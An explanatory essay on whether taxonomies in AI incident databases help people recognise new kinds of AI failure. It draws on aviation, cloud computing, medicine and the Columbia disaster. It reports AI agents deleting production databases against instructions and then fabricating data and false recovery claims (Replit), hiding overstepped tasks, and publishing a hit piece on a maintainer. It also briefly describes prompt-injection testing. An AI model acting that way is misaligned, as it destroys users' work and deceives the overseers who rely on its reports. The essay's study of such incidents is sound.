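# Can taxonomies of past AI incidents help spot new kinds of failure early?

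## What AI incident databases record and how they classify it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or someone alleges that it did. An incident database is a collection of records of such events, each based on one or more reports, usually news stories. The people who run these databases and outside researchers sort the records with taxonomies, which are fixed sets of categories with rules for assigning records to them.

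The AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020, follows a model from transport. According to its website, decades of improvement in safety systems and training have cut aviation deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970, in part because the industry keeps examining its own failures. The database is intended to help AI developers avoid repeating mistakes by letting them look up how earlier systems went wrong. It is disputed whether classifying past incidents also helps people notice kinds of failure that have never occurred before.

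### Incidents, near misses and hazards

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses matter for early warning because they can expose a failure before it causes harm, but the main databases differ in how they treat them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that definitions differ mainly on whether harm must have occurred. Most definitions written for policy require that it has, while broader ones include potential harm. Laws that require companies to report incidents tend to use even narrower definitions.

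AIID uses one of the broader definitions of an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system plays a part. An event counts as near harm only if the system helped set off a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system stopped it. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this test, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its safeguard worked. AIID may therefore never record a failure that a built-in safeguard catches every time, even if the failure is unusual.

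The AIID keeps a separate collection of "issues", which are demonstrated weaknesses that have not led to an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the term after a backlog of such submissions had built up in the review queue. One was a report that slight changes to street signs can fool machine learning systems.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "AI incident" as an event that has led to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) uses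 one term for both. Its definition, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, covers a sudden public event amounting to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that "causes or potentially causes harm".

Uber's self-driving cars that ran red lights are an example of the difference. AIID lists them as Incident 8. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the cars would have caused harm if not for other circumstances around them. Under the OECD's definition, the same event is a hazard. AIAAIC could count it as an incident if its editors consider a car running a red light a disruption or an emergency. Harm and near misses are also hard to tell apart in real reports. In an early round of labelling, annotators marked 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear, according to counts from the AI Incident Database.

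### Where the records come from

People submit published reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors review them. By September 2026, its newest incident was number 1697 and its newest report was number 7977, according to its page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. The number of live records is probably a little lower, since editors retire duplicates. AIAAIC also takes submissions from the public.

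The OECD's monitor, AIM, is mostly automated. A news service supplies about 1,000 clusters of AI-related articles a day, each covering a single event. One language model discards clusters that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incident, hazard or unrelated. The same procedure then runs on the individual articles, and the cluster takes the most common label among them. Another model writes the summary, fills in fields such as harm type and severity, and compares the new entry with the ten most similar old ones to check whether they belong together. The OECD reports about 10 new entries a day in one place and about 30 in another. Even at the lower rate, AIM would add more entries in six months than AIID has gathered in six years, though AIM's figure includes hazards.

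MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes the MIT AI Incident Tracker as a classification of 1,600 incidents from AIID, done by a language model that the company Arcola AI runs. The tracker adds no events of its own, so a trend that appears in both AIID and the tracker has only one source.

All four databases depend on information that someone has made public. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting are likely to be overrepresented, and that harms inside private organisations may be missing. They add that a lack of records for a sector or country is not evidence that it has had no incidents.

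### From a news report to a classified entry

In January 2020 Reuters reported that Facebook had apologised for a technical error that turned the name of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping into a vulgar insult when its software translated posts from Burmese into English. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 414* is based on that report alone.

Under AIID's current rules, the submitter enters a report's text, author and date in a form and suggests whether it describes an incident or an issue. An editor, Khoa Lam for this record, then decides whether it qualifies. The editor checks for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

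The editor also decides whether a report describes a new incident. Another article about the same event joins the existing record. A separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms may become a "variant" of the earlier incident, and any other event gets a new incident number. The editor then writes a title and a short description and names the parties. Incident 414, for example, lists Facebook as the alleged developer and deployer, and Xi Jinping and the Burmese politician Aung San Suu Kyi as the alleged harmed parties. AIID uses the word "alleged" because it does not judge whether the claims it records are true.

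Whoever contributes a taxonomy to the AI Incident Database is responsible for it, according to the database's *List of taxonomies*. The database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page describes how incidents are classified under the harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Two annotators classify each incident independently, and others review the result. The annotators recorded that Incident 414 involved a "special interest intangible harm", a class of harm without observable injury, loss or damage.

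A language model assigned the labels from the two MIT taxonomies. Mylius built the tool and describes it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). It calls the model twice for each incident. The first call summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns the risk categories. The second rates severity from the list of harms alone, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to misclassifications. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about a fifth of incidents.

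The "Novelty" item on AIID's publication checklist covers whether the event already has a record. No step in the ordinary process requires anyone to decide whether the failure is of a new kind. The closest equivalent is a separate national-security view in the MIT tracker, which rates novelty as part of a threat classification, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*.

### Classifying by cause and classifying by harm

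Some taxonomies classify why an incident happened, and others classify what harm it did. The most technical cause taxonomy is Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate it in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, using AIID's Incident 72, another Facebook mistranslation. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew.

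Annotators start with the system's goal, which news reports nearly always make clear. They then look at earlier incidents with the same goal and use them, along with expert knowledge, to infer the technology and then the technical causes. For Incident 72, the goal was translation, and annotators inferred that the technology was a neural network and that the causes were limited training data and distributional bias (roughly, a skew in the data the system learned from). Annotators mark each label "known" or "potential". When experts tried the method on about 12% of the database, they marked about half the labels "known" and half "potential", because public reports contain so little technical detail.

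Annotators infer an incident's cause partly from the labels on earlier incidents. This is quick when the failure is a repeat, but it could mislead them when a new failure only looks like one. However, Pittaras and McGregor left the list of tags open, so annotators can add a tag when none fits.

The MIT causal taxonomy is much coarser. It comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a compilation of risks from many published sources. Its three fields record whether a human or an AI system was the main cause, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 958 of 988 labelled incidents as arising after deployment, so the timing field barely distinguishes between incidents.

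To classify harm, CSET's annotators first separate tangible from intangible harm, then choose among categories such as physical health, financial loss and human rights violations. The MIT domain taxonomy has seven domains and, in AIID's version, 23 subdomains, from unfair discrimination to environmental harm. It fits only loosely among the harm taxonomies, where Sidhu and colleagues place it, because, as Mylius points out, it covers types of risk and has no specific category for physical injury or financial loss. For that reason, the tool also rates harms on a scale based on CSET's. The subdomain "lack of capability or robustness" describes a fault in a system, so an incident can be classified there regardless of the harm that followed. It contains 253 of the 988 incidents. The other four subdomains in the same domain, including one for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human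 ones, contain eight in total.

| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Who applies it | Labels on a Facebook mistranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal, technology, technical cause | Expert annotators | Incident 72: translation; neural network; limited training data, distributional bias |
| MIT causal | Main cause, intent, timing | Language model | Incident 414: AI; unintentional; post-deployment |
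| CSET | Type of harm and who suffered it | Two annotators, with review | Incident 414: special interest intangible harm |
| MIT domain | Area of risk | Language model | Incident 414: lack of capability or robustness |

The cause labels on Incident 414 would group it with other accidents involving working AI products. CSET's label would group it with events that offended or demeaned people, including deliberate ones. Incident 72 has the same AI goal, translation, but its harm places it with wrongful arrests.

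The choice of heading can also affect how people respond to an incident. GMF's labels on Incident 72 suggest collecting more Arabic training data. But no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, according to the AI Incident Database's *Report 1301*, one of 26 reports attached to the incident. A police rule requiring this would probably have prevented the arrest without any change to the software. GMF covers only technical causes, so it has no heading for this missing check, but the MIT subdomain "overreliance and unsafe use" would fit it well.

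AIID hosts several taxonomies because reasonable parties will have good grounds for classifying an incident differently, as McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*. Hand-labelling has not kept up with the database. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted CSET labels on 214 of more than 750 incidents, and GMF labels on 188. Only the machine-assigned labels, now on 1,600 incidents, come close to covering the database.

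### Repeats, new combinations and new kinds of failure

"New" can mean several things, and a taxonomy's value may depend on which meaning is used. A repeat is an incident whose mechanism and harm match one already on record. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing (AI Incident Database (AIID), *Incident 1152*). In April 2026, another coding agent, running in the programming tool Cursor, deleted the production database of the rental-management platform PocketOS and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Whether the second incident is a repeat of the first depends on how finely one describes the mechanism, because the Replit agent overrode an instruction,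 while the Cursor agent misread a routine task. AIID's "variant" is a narrower category that requires the same system.

A new combination is an incident in which known mechanisms or harms occur together in a way not recorded before. Incident 72 is a plausible example. A bad machine translation led to a wrongful arrest in 2017, when both problems were already familiar separately.

A kind of failure is new relative to a set of categories if none of them points to the right response. For example, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases, many of them from tests and developers' own documents, in which an AI agent knowingly oversteps its task and then hides what it did. A reviewer whose only category for malfunction is poor reliability would ask for a more capable model, which might hide its actions better. The useful response is to check logs that the agent cannot alter. This failure is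 less new to someone using the MIT domain taxonomy, which already has a category for AI systems whose goals conflict with their users'. An incident that looks like a repeat can also involve a new kind of failure. According to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent fabricated data to cover up its error, which the label "data loss" would leave out.

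### What counts as early

A new kind of failure can be recognised early, before it causes serious harm. Near misses and hazards are the natural evidence for this, so a database that includes only cases of actual harm cannot provide such early warning. Recognition can also come after the first harm but before many repeats. The Replit and PocketOS deletions were nine months apart, which in principle gave other firms enough time to restrict what their agents could delete.

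"Early" can also mean before outsiders notice, while only the developer or deployer has seen the failure. Databases built from news cannot be early in this sense, because a journalist or victim has already noticed the failure. How quickly they record it after that varies. AIM processes events one to four days old. AIID can lag by years when the AI system's role is slow to emerge. For example, a knife attack on three children in Zürich in October 2024 entered the database in September 2026, with a report on an indictment which described how the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan it.

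### Three views of what the categories do

One view is that a well-sorted record of past failures helps people recognize the next one sooner, because they can compare a puzzling event with thousands of earlier ones. An opposing view is that existing categories hide new kinds of failure, because a reviewer files the event under the closest old category and it gets the usual response for that category. A third view is that people should keep the categories but treat the reports that fit them badly as the ones most worth reading.

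Evidence can help resolve this disagreement. Decades of medicine safety reporting can help show whether coding a report under a standard term hides a new harm. Evidence can also show how long catalogues take to add a category for a new kind of failure, and whether anyone acts in the meantime. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 offer a test of whether AI developers who met something new described it correctly at first or used a familiar label. The third view holds only if the lists are complete enough that a poor fit suggests something new. All three views depend on early cases reaching a database.

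## The case that records of past failures speed recognition

The AI Incident Database (AIID) was founded on the idea that "avoiding repeated AI failures requires making past failures known," as McGregor wrote in the post that launched it, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2021) argued that companies keep making the same mistakes with AI because they have no collective memory of them. Even well-meaning developers fail to imagine what can go wrong once people use their systems.

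### The aviation precedent

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline was United, according to an older NASA newsletter, and it had recently begun encouraging its crews to report safety problems anonymously. United told its own pilots about the near miss, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

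The US aviation regulator responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since April 1976. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and reporters are not punished for what they disclose. Specialists in each branch of aviation analyse the reports and, if one suggests a hazard, alert an organisation with the authority to fix it. The system now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

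The TWA crash is a nearly ideal example for McGregor's view, since it repeated a failure that United had already described, and a warning might have prevented it. But it is better evidence for sharing records than for sorting them, because any pilot flying into Dulles would have seen the relevance of United's report without a taxonomy.

The argument for sorting is that people need to find the right record among thousands. The US accident database that McGregor took as a model lets users filter by aircraft, weather and phase of flight. Before AIID, several people kept lists of AI failures in online documents, and developers had to page through them to find anything relevant. Paeth and colleagues, who edit AIID, argued that records can help prevent repeats only if the information attached to them, such as labels, is good enough. McGregor also recognised that AI is harder to catalogue than aviation,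 because people can use it in any setting. AIID therefore had to accept reports of failures that its founders could not foresee.

McGregor illustrated the benefits with imagined users. A risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation searches for "translate" and finds the wrongful arrest in Incident 72. The officer learns that no technical fix can rule out such errors, but that labelling the text as a machine translation reduces the risk. An engineer working on a self-driving car finds Incident 36, in which a camera system in China shamed a woman for jaywalking after detecting her picture on the side of a bus. The engineer adds pictures of people to the car's safety tests. The second example goes beyond spotting a repeat, because a precedent from one kind of product helps with another. McGregor added that linking to a record helps employees persuade colleagues that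 a risk is real.

### How a precedent helps a responder

Research on decisions under pressure offers one explanation of how records of past failures could speed recognition. Klein (2008) describes a model based on interviews with fire commanders about recent, difficult incidents. A commander compares the fire with patterns learned from earlier ones. The commander uses a matching pattern to judge which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what action is typical. The commander then imagines how that action would play out and adapts it if necessary. If events don't match these expectations, the commander reassesses the situation. In Klein's studies, commanders made about 80% to 90% of their decisions this way.

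A written precedent could do something similar for an engineer who finds a company database empty while an AI coding agent is at work. Without one, the engineer might suspect a hardware fault, an intruder or a colleague. A record of an agent deleting a database gives the problem a name, which makes it easier to search for and explain to others. The engineer can also infer from the record that the agent may still be able to do more damage, and so revoke its access before restoring a backup. Knowing these routine steps leaves the engineer more time to examine details that do not match the record.

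On this view, records of past failures also help people notice new kinds, because people need some expectation of how an event normally goes to be surprised by it. An engineer who has read about several deletions is better placed to notice when something about a new one is odd.

However, Klein's commanders learned their patterns on the job, and reading a database entry is a poor substitute for that experience. Klein also warns that relying on pattern matching alone would be too risky because it sometimes suggests bad options.

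Cloud computing provides more direct evidence, because engineers there keep detailed records of failures and consult them during new ones. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) studied 653 incidents from a year of Microsoft's email service. Of the incidents that recurred, 93.8% did so within 20 days. One type, caused by invalid customer settings, occurred 11 times in 15 days. Engineers build automated workflows for each type of alert. In one example, the software first checks whether the problem is a known issue. If it is, the software goes straight to the remedy, and if not, it gathers more diagnostic data.

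But about a quarter of the incidents, 163, had a new category of root cause. No troubleshooting guide existed for them, and Chen and colleagues warn that the damage could grow while engineers search for one. A catalogue can therefore slow the response to a new failure if people assume it contains the answer.

Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, tested whether records of past incidents improve diagnosis, using about 100,000 incidents from a large cloud provider. For each new incident, their software found similar past ones and gave them to a language model, along with their recorded causes. The model scored 49.7% higher with these examples than without them. The scores were based mainly on how closely its answers matched the engineers' own. All the test incidents were more recent than the ones the software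 could search, as they would be in real use.

This is good evidence that precedents help with diagnosis, at least when the responder is a language model. It probably overstates what AIID could offer, because the cloud archive contained causes established by engineers, and the news reports in AIID seldom give causes. The result is also an average over all the test incidents, so precedents may have helped little or not at all with incidents that had no close match.

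### Matching reports to known incidents

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tried to automate one of the AIID editors' tasks, deciding whether a new report concerns an incident already in the database. They hoped that automating it would also make emerging patterns of failure quicker to analyse.

They used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, from an October 2024 copy of the database. Their software converts each report's title and text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. It does the same for each incident, then ranks the incidents by how closely their embeddings match the report's. They trained several models on three quarters of the data and tested them on 475 reports.

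The main measure was how often the correct incident appeared among the top three. The best model placed it there for 98.2% of reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard keyword search. The model's figure fell to 77.2% with titles alone. In a separate test, Russo and colleagues trained the model on progressively more reports, starting with the oldest. Accuracy rose from 92.1% with 571 reports to 95.3% with 2,855, although it dipped to 88.3% in between.

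These results are strong, but the task is narrower than recognising a repeat. The software matches reports of the same event, which tend to share names and places. In Russo and colleagues' example, two articles about a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in a warehouse both mention Amazon, New Jersey and the repellent. A repeat would be another robot releasing another chemical at another company, and Russo and colleagues did not test whether the software would connect the two incidents.

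It also did not test new kinds of failure. Every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so there was always a right answer. The software ranks the existing incidents even when none is a good match, and it has no "none of these" option. Chen and colleagues did include that option when they had a language model choose the past incident with the same cause. Researchers could test AIID's records in a similar way by removing some incidents entirely and checking whether reports about them get unusually low similarity scores. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss causes that a report does not state explicitly.

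The AI Incident Database's own website shows how hard it is to match different events. Its page on Incident 1152, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a database, lists similar incidents chosen by editors and others suggested automatically based on textual similarity. The editors chose a case from the same month in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding tool, deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a series of commands. The automatic suggestions were a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas, a security robot that fell into a fountain and a chess channel that YouTube banned by mistake. Russo and colleagues built a different tool, which might do better.

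Even a deliberate search can miss many relevant incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) searched 3,754 records from AIID and the AIAAIC Repository for incidents involving AI agents, partly by using the names of 98 agent products, and kept 695 incidents. It then checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over and found 23 that should have been included. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones. This is an argument for better labels, because a precedent can help only the people who find it.

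### How a catalogue exposes gaps in testing

A catalogue can also help before anything goes wrong if developers compare it with their tests. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, did this with a new catalogue of 487 events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and September 2026. According to Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), one intended use of the catalogue is to answer "has this happened before" during an incident.

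Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and merged duplicates among 602 candidates. Each record needs a source they could retrieve and a sentence quoted from it that supports the claim. Each record also has a permanent number, which it keeps if its classification changes.

The coding rules separate several things that other lists often mix. One field records whether the agent acted, was itself the target, or produced output that a person acted on. Another records how the event became public, and a third records whether anyone suffered real harm. The Replit deletion counts as real harm, but a demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data does not, because no harm to customers was documented. Of the 487 records, 184 involve real harm.

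Kumar and colleagues then compared the registry with InjecAgent, a widely used set of tests for AI agents. InjecAgent tests for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. It combines 17 tools that a user might give an agent with 62 attacks, which makes 1,054 cases. The comparison had three steps:

1. They assigned each test case to one of the registry's 12 "surfaces", or types of system. The cases covered only three: 434 involved workplace assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 coding agents.
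2. They looked at what triggered the failure. In all 1,054 cases, it was an attacker.
3. They looked for recorded failures that the tests could not reproduce. The registry holds 92 with no adversary, and 87 of these caused real harm. They include destructive commands and posts that nobody asked the agent to publish.

Developers could act on the comparison by testing how an agent behaves when it has excessive permissions, or when it has to recover from an error, with no attacker involved. A developer who had done so after the Replit deletion might have found the same weakness in another agent before that agent reached a customer's database. The categories help because the gap is much easier to see once every record has a field for whether an adversary was present.

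InjecAgent was designed to test one type of attack, so it understandably leaves out failures without an attacker. The comparison shows that a good score on InjecAgent is weak evidence of an agent's overall safety. Showing that the field as a whole has neglected such failures would require similar comparisons with other test sets. The method also requires at least one such failure to have been recorded, so it can prevent repeats but cannot reveal a gap that no incident has yet exposed.

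The registry has weaknesses of its own. One person assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second checked them while able to see them, so there is no measure of how often independent reviewers would agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how any safeguard performed, so most of the records cannot be used to test the view that precedents supply known remedies.

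### Are most new failures combinations of old ones?

All the evidence so far concerns failures already recorded. Defenders of this view can reply that most failures that look new are new combinations of familiar ones, so old records still help. McGregor's self-driving car example combines a known weakness of image recognition with a new product. Chen and colleagues found that a quarter of incidents had new root causes, which seems to count against this reply. But their categories were very specific, and a broader list might have treated many of the same incidents as familiar.

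That flexibility is also a problem for the reply, because almost any event is a combination of known parts if described generally enough. A fairer test is whether the known remedies for the parts would be enough for the whole. Two AIID records show how this test works in practice.

The first is the Replit deletion of July 2025, in which an AI agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Software and people had destroyed databases long before AI agents existed, and the standard precautions of limited permissions and separate backups apply here too. But the agent also produced fake data and test results, and it delayed recovery by wrongly claiming that the deletion could not be undone. Language models were already known to make false statements, and the remedy is to check what they say. Both kinds of failure were therefore familiar, and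 the known remedies are adequate when used together.

It is hard to recognise both the deletion and the agent's false reports at once. An engineer who treats the Replit case as an ordinary deletion might ask the agent what happened and believe the answer. AIID's description could help others avoid this mistake because it mentions the fabricated results and the false claim about recovery. The risk labels alone would not help, since they classify the event only as a system failure involving a lack of capability or robustness. The details of a precedent also matter for the PocketOS deletion, where the agent misread a routine task, which makes the Gemini CLI case a closer match than Replit. The PocketOS agent also deleted the backups, so the useful lesson from earlier deletions was to keep backups where an agent cannot reach them.

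The second record is a harder test. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, turned down a code contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent researched him and published a post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*. Shambaugh describes the event as "first-of-its-kind" in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

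Yet Shambaugh explained it by combining existing terms, calling it an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Security specialists already knew about influence operations and about attacks on the people who control widely used software. This supports the reply, because familiar concepts helped him explain quickly why a hostile blog post might matter to anyone who uses the software.

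Existing categories were enough to describe the event but only partly enough to guide the response, because the known remedies fit less well. A victim of online harassment can publish a rebuttal, report the account or ask the person responsible to stop. In this case, nobody knew at first who was running the agent, so there was no person to ask. The account posted an apology, but that is weak evidence that an agent will behave differently, since its behavior depends on its instructions and on whoever controls it. People also had to find the operator, who later came forward, and decide how open-source projects should deal with agents.

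AIID's suggestions would not have helped much either. The editors linked the record to a related incident: the news site Ars Technica retracted an article about the affair because it contained apparently AI-generated quotes. The three automatic suggestions were two cases of biased text analysis and the theft of cryptocurrency from an investment fund in 2016. Shambaugh found the relevant precedents from his own knowledge of security.

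## The case that existing categories hide new kinds of failure

People build taxonomies from past incidents, so a new kind of failure has no category of its own when it first appears. It usually resembles some older failure, so a reviewer with a fixed list will tend to file it under the older failure's category. On this view, the comparison with precedents that McGregor recommends also leads people to misclassify new failures.

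Such mistakes are hard to discover afterwards because a misfiled record looks like any other in its category. It also makes the list of categories seem more complete than it is, since every incident appears to fit. A catalogue could therefore grow for years while its most important records sat under ordinary headings that nobody had a reason to recheck.

Existing categories could hide a new kind of failure in three ways. Reviewers may stop investigating once a label seems to fit. The form they fill in may have no place for the detail that makes the event new. Or the label may prompt a standard response that is wrong for this case.

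### Do people stop looking once a label fits?

Doctors face a similar risk when they settle on a diagnosis too early. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised experiment on what happens when a list of possible diagnoses leaves out the right one.

In Berlin, 90 fourth-year medical students each diagnosed the same six simulated patients, all short of breath. For each patient, the students watched a short video and then chose from 30 tests, such as a chest X-ray or a recording of heart sounds. They could order as many as they liked before giving a diagnosis and rating their confidence in it.

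A control group of 30 students gave only a final diagnosis. Another 31 also wrote down and ranked every diagnosis they considered. The remaining 29 did the same using a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one for three of the six patients. The list had two versions, each covering the three patients the other left out. The researchers gave each student in this group one version at random, so that easy cases would not favour either listed or unlisted diagnoses. They also warned these students that the right answer might be missing.

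| Condition | Wrong diagnoses | Tests ordered | Time per patient | Confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 51% | 24.1 | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| No list, but wrote down alternatives | 47% | 22.0 | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| List with the right diagnosis | 25% | 23.1 | 3 min 52 s | 73 |
| List without the right diagnosis | 57% | 23.4 | 4 min 20 s | 68 |

A list that included the right diagnosis halved the error rate. The rate rose from 51% to 57% when the list left out the right diagnosis, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for case difficulty, Kämmer and colleagues estimated that the incomplete list reduced accuracy by three percentage points, with a plausible range from a 15-point loss to a nine-point gain. They designed the study to detect large effects, so a moderate harm remains possible.

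The students with an incomplete list ordered about as many tests as the control group and took longer over each patient. They wrote down the right diagnosis as one possibility 66% of the time, compared with 69% for students who wrote down alternatives without a list. They were more confident than the control group but no more accurate. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that an incomplete list cuts an investigation short. It better supports the concern that a list makes people surer of a wrong answer, and a reviewer who feels sure is probably less likely to ask for a second opinion.

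On these figures, a list would reduce errors overall if it contained the right answer in more than about one case in five. If most incidents are repeats, that is a good argument for using lists in everyday triage, the first decision about what a report is and who should handle it. It is less reassuring about new kinds of failure, because the list leaves those out.

The experiment applies only partly to AI incidents. The participants were students, and the patients had typical symptoms. More importantly, every diagnosis missing from the list was a known disease, so students could recall it. Someone triaging a new kind of AI failure cannot recall a category that nobody has invented, so the experiment may understate the danger that existing categories will hide the failure.

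It also tested a list of options, whereas many people who consult an incident database see a label that someone has already chosen. Kämmer and colleagues cite evidence that doctors read heart traces less accurately when a computer gives them a wrong interpretation. Those doctors are in a position closer to that of people using the MIT AI Incident Tracker, where a language model has already classified each incident.

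The review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (2019) reports mixed results from other research on diagnostic checklists. The results may depend on when people use the checklist. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier studies in which both novice and expert clinicians made fewer errors when they used a checklist to review a diagnosis they had already reached. An incident reviewer could similarly write down what happened before opening the list of categories.

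### Forms record what their designers thought to ask

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, argue that the instructions investigators follow influence which causes they find. Every investigation manual contains an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. Investigators look for the kinds of causes the model describes, and their organisation then treats the causes they find as the problems to fix. If an accident had a cause outside the model, the organisation may neither find nor fix it, and the investigation will still look complete.

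Lundberg and colleagues' evidence is an analysis of eight accident investigation manuals. They examined each manual's assumptions about how accidents happen, the factors it covered and the steps it prescribed. All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models, in which, roughly, several causes combine along a path that leads to the accident. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organisation and information.

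Users may not notice these assumptions. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, has published a similar criticism that the models behind investigation methods are rarely visible or explicitly recognised. A whole industry can also share one method. Sweden's nuclear industry had used the same method since the 1990s when *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) surveyed the alternatives for the country's nuclear regulator. Any gap in that method would have affected every plant's records.

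This is a good reason to expect blind spots, but only indirect evidence of them. An analysis of manuals cannot show how many causes investigators missed, and a skilled investigator may look beyond the manual. Time, money and access also limit what investigators find.

In Incident 72, for example, police wrongfully arrested someone over a mistranslated post without checking the translation, and the GMF taxonomy has no heading for that missing check. AIID also keeps the news reports, so the detail is lost only to researchers who count labels without opening the record. A form's fields are therefore most harmful when people discard the original account or stop reading it.

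### How NASA came to treat foam strikes as familiar

Pieces of insulating foam often broke off the space shuttle's external fuel tank during launch and hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. The original design rules prohibited this, because parts of the orbiter's heat protection were so delicate that lightly pressing a thumbnail into them left a mark. After the first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. But the orbiters kept landing safely, and according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA staff gradually came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem to handle between flights.

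NASA's categories made this change official. NASA called a problem "in-family" if the agency had already experienced, analysed and understood it, and "out-of-family" if it was outside the expected range or had never occurred before. This gave NASA an explicit category for new problems, which the ordinary AIID process lacks.

Another label, "In-Flight Anomaly", meant that someone had to resolve a problem before the next launch or show that it was not dangerous. In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the bipod ramp, a fitting near the point where the tank joined the orbiter, and struck one of the booster rockets. NASA had classified every earlier known loss from that fitting as an In-Flight Anomaly. This time managers only assigned an "action" to find the cause, and they let the deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

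On January 16, 2003, foam from the same fitting hit Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, and it was at first correctly classified as "out of family." Under NASA's procedures, the engineers who analysed it should have become a "Tiger Team" with defined responsibilities and a direct line to shuttle managers. Instead, they worked as a separate group that no manager clearly led.

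The milder description then spread through logs and conversations. Someone wrote in a log that the foam seemed similar in size to the piece lost in October. On January 22, a safety official reported hearing that the strike was "in-family". That morning, managers cancelled a request for military photographs of the wing, which engineers had sought through three channels. A flight director told the crew that the same thing had happened on several other flights and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The foam had breached the heat protection on the front edge of the wing, and on February 1 Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

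The October strike was a poor precedent because the foam, though similar in size and from the same place, hit a booster rather than the wing. The board found that managers did not examine this difference. They compared the strikes by where the foam came from, although the danger depended on what it hit.

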